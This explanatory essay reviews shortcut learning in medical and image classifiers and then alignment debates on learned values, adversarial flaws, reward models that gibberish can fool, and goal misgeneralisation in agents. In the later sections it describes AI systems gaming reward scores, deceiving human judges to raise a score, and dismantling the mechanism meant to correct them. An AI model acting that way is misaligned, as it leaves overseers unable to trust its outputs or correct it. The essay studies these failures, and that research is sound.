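Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a network on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images to detect signs of pneumonia. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from both places together, but only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone.

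The pooled score can be higher than either separate score because the hospital itself predicts the label. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 91% of the pooled images with pneumonia but only 20% of those without it. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

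$$\frac{1 + 0.91 - 0.20}{2} \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

They also trained a network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Technicians put a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and its appearance differs between hospitals. Covering the token would not hide the hospital, because other parts of the image also reveal it. When the team divided each image in a sample from NIH into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

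This shows that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC on Indiana images |
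|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on images from the familiar hospitals, but not on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. It is less certain that the shortcut made the network worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals in the last column overlap. The original pooled network scored 0.815 there, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks each trained at a single hospital. In that comparison, pooling inflated the test result for the familiar hospitals, but there was no sign that it harmed performance in Indiana.

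A classifier trained and used in a single hospital can still have this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

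### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so many developers took them from one collection and X-rays of other people from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the label perfectly. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports that most published papers took their non-COVID images from a database of children aged one to five. A network could separate those from X-rays of adult COVID-19 patients by the patient's age.

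In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined what networks learn when trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Following the usual approach, they combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 older images from the NIH. They also made a second dataset from two Spanish collections, which they expected to contain fewer misleading cues because both collections came from the same region and research team. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other dataset, losing roughly half of their advantage over guessing (0.5).

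The team checked other explanations for the drop. It also occurred with simpler networks, and with the original networks when the team counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then looked for the cues with saliency maps, which show how much each pixel affects the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. An image generator trained to turn negative X-rays into positive ones, and the reverse, also changed the markers and borders. It changed how cloudy the lungs looked as well, which is a real sign of the disease, so the networks may also have learned something medically relevant.

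To test the markers directly, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. For the negative image, the network's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50% (from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds). Only four of 1,000 random swaps of equally large patches raised it more. For the positive image, the probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, though none of the random swaps lowered it as much. The marker clearly mattered in this pair, but it was not the network's only cue. Moving the shoulders in another negative image to the top corners, where they usually appear in positive images, also raised the network's probability of COVID-19.

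Testing a classifier at another hospital may not reveal that it relies on a misleading cue if the cue is common to both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient position differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. They infer that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the rest came from shared cues. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube. It might then perform well at every hospital but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

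*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt to remove the obvious cues. The researchers avoided large age differences and low-quality copies of images, and cropped the X-rays to the lungs. Their networks still learned cues specific to the source of the data. One possible reason is that a hospital may use a particular machine only on its COVID-19 ward, so traces of the machine in the image reveal the diagnosis.

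These failures may have affected few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the team worked, that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent". At least one model the team examined, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Ink on the skin

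In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether the purple ink that doctors use to mark suspicious moles affects a network approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) before and after marking them, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

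| Photographs | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles correctly cleared | False alarms among 107 harmless moles | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

Each row covers the same moles, so differences between patients can't explain the extra false alarms. Heat maps also linked them to the ink. The AUROC fell much less than the share of harmless moles cleared, because the ink raised scores for melanomas and harmless moles alike. The network still ranked most melanomas above most harmless moles, but many harmless moles now scored above the warning threshold. Cropping gave better results than even the photographs without ink, so the ink was probably not the only part of the surroundings that mattered. Cropping had also helped with animals at new camera-trap sites.

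Winkler and colleagues suggest that the training set contained more ink around melanomas than around harmless moles. Branwen doubts that relying on the ink is necessarily a fault. If doctors mark the moles that worry them, the ink is useful evidence, and a network that uses it may be more accurate in practice. Winkler's team marked every mole in the experiment, which removed this connection. Branwen proposes testing the network in various hospitals and following each case to a final diagnosis. Studies in ordinary clinics are feasible. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) examined a network in primary care clinics across Australia.

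Whether ink is a shortcut depends on what designers want the network to do. Designers who want the best overall prediction may welcome the doctor's opinion, which the ink conveys, but a network meant to give a second opinion partly repeats the first if it responds to the ink. AI Futures makes a similar point. The network did better without the ink, clearing many more harmless moles in the unmarked photographs, but AI Futures wrongly says it did far worse.

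Rulers may have caused a similar problem in an earlier skin-cancer classifier. Dermatologists tend to measure only the moles that concern them, and one of the researchers told a journalist that the program was more likely to call a mole malignant if the picture included a ruler. Branwen notes that it is unclear how the team discovered or fixed this.

### Horses, insects and sheep

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) compared two kinds of classifier on a standard collection of photographs. According to Branwen's summary, an older design that used hand-built image features had learned a shortcut, recognising horses by a copyright tag on the pictures. The neural network used the correct parts of the picture for horses, although it may have recognised airplanes by the sky behind them.

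Thomas Dietterich, who co-proposed the familiarity hypothesis, described a mistake in his own work. His students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles in the alcohol formed different patterns on different days, so the patterns indicated the class. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Photographing the insects in random order would have broken the link between bubbles and class. In a competition to identify fish, a competitor's network similarly did well at first but failed on the organisers' validation images. The type of fish could be predicted from the boat where the photograph was taken.

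The evidence is weaker for commercial services whose training images outsiders cannot inspect. In *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), a *Nautilus* article, the scientist Janelle Shane showed that Microsoft Azure's image service reported sheep in empty green fields. She also found that image-recognition programs labeled sheep as cats when they were indoors, as dogs when someone held them and as flowers when they were painted orange. The programs labeled goats in trees as birds or giraffes.

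These examples are anecdotes. Shane doesn't report how many pictures she tried, and surprising mistakes are more fun to share than correct answers. She used another program, NeuralTalk2, for most of the examples in a related Twitter thread, so Azure may not have made every mistake. Her explanation, that the programs associate sheep with grassy landscapes, fits the examples. Testing it would require running the programs on photographs of the same fields with and without sheep, and counting how often the output includes sheep.

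### How common such failures are

Case reports show that classifiers learn unintended cues in practice, and they often describe how someone noticed. They can't show how often this happens, because researchers are more likely to publish a striking failure than a check that found nothing, and some shortcuts may never be discovered. Estimating the frequency would require checking a representative sample of classifiers, including those that nobody suspects.

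Branwen accepts that the way people collect data can create misleading patterns, a problem called dataset bias, but thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger. He argues that if dataset bias often made deployed systems useless, critics should be able to name many of them instead of repeating a legend. Developers also guard against it by varying the brightness and colours of training images, starting from networks trained on large and varied collections, and inspecting heat maps. Branwen cites an older comparison in which a car classifier's score fell from 57% to 36% on a different collection of images, which is a large drop but not a complete failure.

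The X-ray studies support part of this view. Networks for pneumonia and COVID-19 did worse on images from elsewhere, but still better than chance. None of the medical cases involves a widely used system that had become entirely useless. However, a diagnostic system can harm patients without being useless if doctors rely on an accuracy figure that doesn't apply to their hospital.

The same studies weaken Branwen's case that normal precautions are enough. Zech et al. and DeGrave et al. both took such precautions, starting from networks trained on ImageNet and testing them on held-out images. The networks still relied on shortcuts, which these tests missed because the held-out images came from the same sources as the training images and contained the same cues. Varying the brightness would not remove a metal token, and networks tend to learn such simple cues first. Heat maps revealed some of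 the problems, but only after someone decided to look. The network that reacted to ink had already received approval as a medical device.

*Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites a systematic review by Roberts and colleagues, which found that the models for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans had no potential clinical use because of flawed methods and biases. Not all of those flaws were shortcuts, and developers were working quickly with poor data, so the finding may not apply to other fields. Still, it suggests that serious problems with data are not rare.

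Branwen also argues that dataset bias tends to limit itself, because a system's mistakes provide new examples for the next round of training. This works only if someone notices the mistake and records the correct label. If a network misses a collapsed lung and no doctor reviews the image, the developers receive no correction and may add the X-ray to the next training set with the wrong label.

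## What alignment researchers infer from image classifiers

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, often use image classifiers as an analogy for systems that learn human values. If a network can learn "face" from pictures, another might learn human values from examples. It might also fail in strange situations, as classifiers can fail on strange pictures, and the damage could be much greater. The analogy depends on how similar learning human values is to learning "face", and on whether the two learned concepts would be used in the same way.

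### Faces and human values

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists what she sees as gaps in the argument that highly capable AI would probably lead to disaster. Part of that argument is Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. For example, if someone listed everything people value except avoiding boredom, a powerful machine that followed the list might fill the future with a single perfect moment, repeated forever.

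Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet image generators almost never leave out the nose when they produce faces. Nearly all the faces she saw on a website of generated portraits had normal features, although one was made of neon green goo. She says a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, much as an adult writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. A network trained on a lot of data is more likely to get everything slightly wrong than to omit one thing entirely.

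She then argues that slightly wrong values may be good enough. People's values already differ, and a future shaped by someone else's values need not be a catastrophe. So an AI's values would only have to be within some distance $d$ of a person's, and more training data should make $d$ smaller. She makes an exception for the case where training produces a system that has quite different goals but pretends to share its designers', because $d$ could then be any size.

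The observation about faces is sound, since networks learn many details that nobody lists for them. Davis (2024) adds in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that language models put English adjectives in the usual order, though nobody programmed the rule.

The inference from learning faces to learning values is weaker. Millions of photographs show complete faces, but there is no similar collection for human values, and people disagree about many of the labels it would need. Grace's point about small errors also concerns typical cases. A network that is very accurate on average can still be badly wrong on a few inputs, which matters if something is searching for them.

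### The most face-like image

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, accepted in a reply on Twitter that AI systems can work out what a face is. But he thought that if you asked one for the most face-like image possible, the result would not look human.

In the discussion, one commenter thought Soares's request was confused. The generators Grace had in mind turn a list of random numbers, called latents, into a picture. The latents follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. The commenter gave that list to StyleGAN2-ADA, a well-known face generator, and got a normal face. Soares might instead have meant the picture that maximises a classifier's "face" logit, but the commenter didn't see why that mattered, since nobody generates faces that way.

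A second commenter replied that it matters because of how an AI would use a learned concept of value. A generator draws a typical example $x$ from a distribution $p$, while a system choosing between actions looks for whichever one gets the highest score $s$:

$$x \sim p(x) \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad x^* = \arg\max_x \, s(x)$$

As with fooling images, a search may find a rare input whose score is far too high, and a sample of typical cases would probably miss it. In another of the commenter's examples, someone who wants an excellent essay needs to recognise quality, and the most probable essay under a language model may be a single word.

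The image experiments partly support Soares. Searches on ordinary classifiers mostly produced static or abstract patterns. The search on an adversarially trained classifier produced recognisable animals, but it had to stay near its starting image, so it doesn't show what an unlimited search would find. People may also be an imperfect standard. Another participant suspected that an image made to maximise the response of one person's face-detecting brain circuits would look disturbing too.

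The first side's best proposal was to combine the score with a model of what is typical. Some image generators already do this, using a classifier to steer a generative model towards the requested content. A simplified version looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, \big[ s(x) + \lambda \log p(x) \big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much typicality counts. An AI could plan in a similar way, with a model of likely futures in place of a model of likely pictures. The proposal's supporter pointed out that image generators have kept improving as engineers scaled them up, without drifting towards monstrous faces.

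The second commenter objected that this gives up quality to get typicality. The loss is small for faces, because a good picture of a face is also a typical one. It could be large for plans, since the best plan may be one that nobody has tried. Here is a made-up example with three plans.

| Plan | Score $s$ | $\log p$ | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | −1 | 5 |
| Unusual but better | 9 | −10 | 9 |
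| Exploits a mistake in the score | 20 | −30 | 0 |

The search picks the plan that exploits the mistake when $\lambda$ is below about 0.52 and the ordinary plan when it is above that, so no setting makes it pick the better plan. If the exploit were even less typical, with a $\log p$ of −40, the search would pick the better plan at a setting of 0.4. The method can therefore find improvements if the score's mistakes are much less typical than real improvements, but nobody has shown whether this would be true of an AI's plans.

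The objector suggested training a generator on every kind of image except faces, then steering it with a face classifier, and predicted that normal faces would be very hard to get. The supporter replied that engineers can retrain a planning model on its own results, so that new things gradually become typical, and that people imagine unfamiliar futures without much difficulty. Neither reported running this experiment.

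Asking a generator only for high-scoring examples doesn't avoid the problem, as a commenter on Davis's essay explains. Suppose only one in $10^{100}$ random sequences of button presses gets past the first enemy in a video game. A million recorded games of random play will almost certainly include no successes, so a model trained on them has no examples of success. Its answer to a request for a winning game would depend on how it generalises, just as a classifier's label for an unfamiliar picture does.

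### Whether training can remove the mistakes

A search can exploit a learned score only if the score is wrong for some inputs. In 2018, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed about whether better training could remove such errors.

Yudkowsky expected any function learned by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to contain "weird squiggles" like those that adversarial examples reveal. Adversarial examples are unusual inputs that seem normal by the standards of the training data but get an answer the designers never intended. He thought no realistic amount of computing power would remove the squiggles. He also predicted that nobody would have a competitive training method without such flaws by the time people were trying to build human-level AI. He still supported work on the problem, and said he would recommend giving Ian Goodfellow,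 a leading researcher on adversarial examples, $1 billion if Goodfellow could use it productively.

Christiano thought the existing evidence suggested that classifiers fail on slightly altered pictures because the networks are too small and have too little training data. The smallest network that classifies all such pictures correctly is probably larger than the smallest one that gets most pictures right, and it needs more data. He expected adversarial training to make a large enough network withstand these alterations, given enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

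Christiano argued that if the inputs change, engineers can retrain the network on the new ones. But he did not think retraining would help when a single error is intolerable, for example because the system's mistake is to dismantle the mechanism that was supposed to correct it.

An artificial example that Davis describes shows how a network can be almost perfectly accurate and still have many such flaws. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a larger one of radius 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. The network's boundary was an ellipsoid, which can be written as

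$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i^2 = 1$$

The network classifies points with a sum below 1 as "inner" and points with a sum above 1 as "outer". For the boundary to lie between the spheres along every axis, each $\alpha_i$ has to be between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. But a random point's length is spread over all the dimensions, so its sum depends mostly on the average of the $\alpha_i$. Suppose half of them are 0.4 and half are 1.2, all outside that range. Their average is 0.8, so a random point on the inner sphere has a sum of about 0.8 and one on the outer sphere has a sum of about 1.35. The network classifies both correctly. But a point on the inner sphere that lies on an axis with $\alpha_i = 1.2$ has a sum of 1.2, so the network misclassifies it as "outer".

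After training on a million points, Gilmer's network made no errors on 10 million random points, but most of its axes were wrong. This result supports Yudkowsky's expectation that ordinary training leaves flaws that a search can find. It doesn't show that more capacity or adversarial training would fail to remove those flaws.

Davis thinks the later evidence leans towards Christiano. He cites an adversarially trained digit classifier whose answers changed only when a search altered the pictures in ways people could understand, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7. He gives more weight to experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, in which image changes computed on an adversarially trained network also changed what people saw. He concludes that removing the flaws may be feasible with better and perhaps more expensive methods, but says he is not an expert and that it may be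 too early to decide.

One commenter replied that adversarial training treats the symptoms by making a network rely less on particular features. It also requires engineers to specify which changes an attacker can make. For pictures, they can limit how much each pixel changes and assume the label stays the same. But if the "attacker" is a powerful AI searching for ways to change the world, there is no obvious limit to set, and a small change to a plan can turn a good result into a bad one. People would have to label the new cases, which is slow, and the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues suggest that people can be misled too.

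Another commenter suggested that larger networks may come to resemble human vision without adversarial training, since a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose shape over texture 87% of the time, close to the human figure of 96%. The first commenter suspected that researchers had been aiming at that measure, in which case other differences from human vision might remain.

The image evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Adversarial training has made classifiers much more resistant to small changes, as Christiano expected, but the networks that Reznik and colleagues tested still disagreed with people about images that differed more from the originals. The "competitive" part of Yudkowsky's prediction also matters, because the adversarially trained network that Santurkar and colleagues used was far less accurate on ordinary photographs than a standard one. Christiano's claim is hard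 to refute because any failure could be due to too little network capacity or data.

### Reward models

Chatbots provide a closer test than pictures of faces. To train a chatbot, developers often collect people's judgements of which answers are better and use them to fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The reward model learns from human labels, as a classifier does, and its score is a target for another system to maximise, like the score in Soares's argument.

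In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran two searches for meaningless text that a reward model would score highly. They mainly targeted the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. For each of 100 prompts, they compared eight results from each search with an answer by GPT-5, a leading language model of 2025.

| Text given to the reward model | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
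|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random text | −3.42 | 0% |
| Gibberish from one search | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish from the other search | 43.78 | 100% |

This is close to what Soares predicted. The reward model ranked ordinary answers well, but the highest-scoring text the searches found was nothing like a good answer. Random text scored badly, so unfamiliarity alone did not produce high scores. Finding these failures required a search, as it does with fooling images.

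The team designed its searches to move away from ordinary language and did not penalise them for doing so. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that training a chatbot normally leads to gibberish. The developers' penalty is a version of the proposal to combine a score with a model of what is typical.

Less extreme failures can occur in readable text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. This is the same kind of shortcut as relying on the ink around suspicious moles, except that a chatbot trained on the score can learn to add apologies. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examines process reward models, which score the steps of an argument. Systems trained on their scores reached nearly perfect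 scores while their accuracy stagnated, and part of the score gain came from changes in style.

Researchers often measure this kind of failure with a second reward model that played no part in the training. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the two scores as the amount of overoptimisation:

$$\text{gap} = s_{\text{optimised}}(x) - s_{\text{held-out}}(x)$$

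If the trained system's answers score 9 on the first model and 4 on the second, the gap is 5. A small gap is only weakly reassuring, because both models may have learned the same wrong cue.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) applies the remedy Christiano had in mind. It trains a language model to find answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low, then adds the most suspicious answers to the first model's training data. But Zhang and colleagues point out that this kind of search produces readable text, so it may not fix failures on gibberish. It also misses any mistake that the two reward models share.

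Making the reward model larger has not been enough so far to stop further optimisation from eventually making the real results worse. According to *Reward Under Attack*, Gao and colleagues found in 2023 experiments that larger reward models delay the point at which this happens but do not prevent it. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe the same work as showing that the problem gets worse with size.

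### Knowing a concept and acting on it

People arguing about classifiers and human values often merge the claim that an AI will not learn the intended concept with the claim that it will learn the concept but act on something else. Better training data would help with a failure to learn, but a better understanding of what people want won't change an AI that already understands this and pursues another goal.

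People discussing Grace's essay disagreed about which claim Yudkowsky had made. One side quoted his 2008 essay, which describes the real problem as communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good". This is a claim about learning, and the faces in Grace's essay are evidence against its simplest version. The other side said they had spent a decade explaining that a powerful AI will of course know what people care about, and that the difficulty is making it care.

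The two positions are partly compatible, because it matters when an AI learns the concept. Hibbard's plan required a network to learn to recognise happiness first, so that engineers could use what it had learned as a more powerful machine's goal. An AI that worked out human values only after becoming powerful would do so too late for this plan, which needs systems that understand happiness well enough while engineers can still correct them. This looks more achievable than it did in 2008, because language models can discuss human preferences in detail, but that doesn't show that engineers can turn a concept into a reliable goal.

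A network can also learn a slightly different concept from its labels than the designers intended. If people judge from short videos whether someone is happy, they will sometimes be wrong in predictable ways. A network that learns "looks happy to the people judging" will match their labels better than one that learns "is happy". The difference may hardly matter for sorting videos, but a system that tries to maximise the happiness score could raise it by deceiving the judges.

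Because a plain classifier has no goal, it can provide evidence only about learning. Researchers need agents to test the other claim.

### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. In an unfamiliar setting, an agent may become incompetent, or it may stay competent but pursue something other than the intended goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. A misgeneralising agent can do more damage than one that gets stuck, because it can still avoid obstacles and find its way to a bad outcome.

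The team's definition has two conditions. The agent gets little reward in the new setting, and its behaviour $\tau$ satisfies, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

The left side is how likely the behaviour would be from an "agent", a system pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is how likely it would be from a "device", a system that pursues no goal. A robot that crashes into a wall is better described as a device, while one that drives skilfully to the wrong address is better described as an agent.

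Alignment researchers' best-known experiment used CoinRun, the video game in which the agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of the test levels, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate is little evidence that it was looking for the coin.

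In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. As with the pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, training had not determined which cue mattered, so going to the gem is a mistake only if the designers meant "line" and not "yellow thing".

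CoinRun doesn't clearly show an AI that knows its intended goal and ignores it, although it is often cited as an example. During training, the agent had no need to treat the coin as separate from the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that such an agent might not recognise a coin in a new place. An earlier write-up of the experiment reports an analysis of the network's internals. The network responded to the coin in some way, but its estimate of future reward rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall. The failure may therefore be more like a classifier relying on a shortcut than an agent recognising the intended goal and pursuing a different one.

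*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that comes closer. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The team then replaced the expert with a partner that always used a wrong order. The agent followed the partner skilfully and kept losing points. When the team instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually score 0 or 1, so following the wrong partner was much worse than becoming incompetent. The agent's past reward was part of its input, so it had the information it needed to notice its mistake, but it may not have learned what a falling score meant.

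Shah and colleagues also extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning. They require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they test roughly by asking whether a little further training would be enough for it to do the task. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten examples of working out sums with two unknown numbers. The model in each example first asked the user for the missing values. Given "6 + 2", Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It could do the arithmetic, but its behaviour fitted the rule "always ask a question first", which had worked in every example.

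A classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them could also fit this broader definition, since it may be very good at recognising grass. But Langosco and colleagues point out that ability and goal are hard to separate in ordinary classification. They cite adversarial examples, where researchers disagree about whether the network has failed at all. In a game, experimenters can measure the suspected goal directly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this with a maze in which keys are useful only for opening chests. The test levels have at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably collecting keys for their own sake.

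More varied training often helps, as it did when the coin was placed elsewhere in a few CoinRun training levels. But in Langosco and colleagues' maze with cheese in the top right-hand corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region. In both cases, the designers knew which cue was misleading and could separate it from the goal. Someone training a more general system would have to guess which of its successes depend on a coincidence in the training data.
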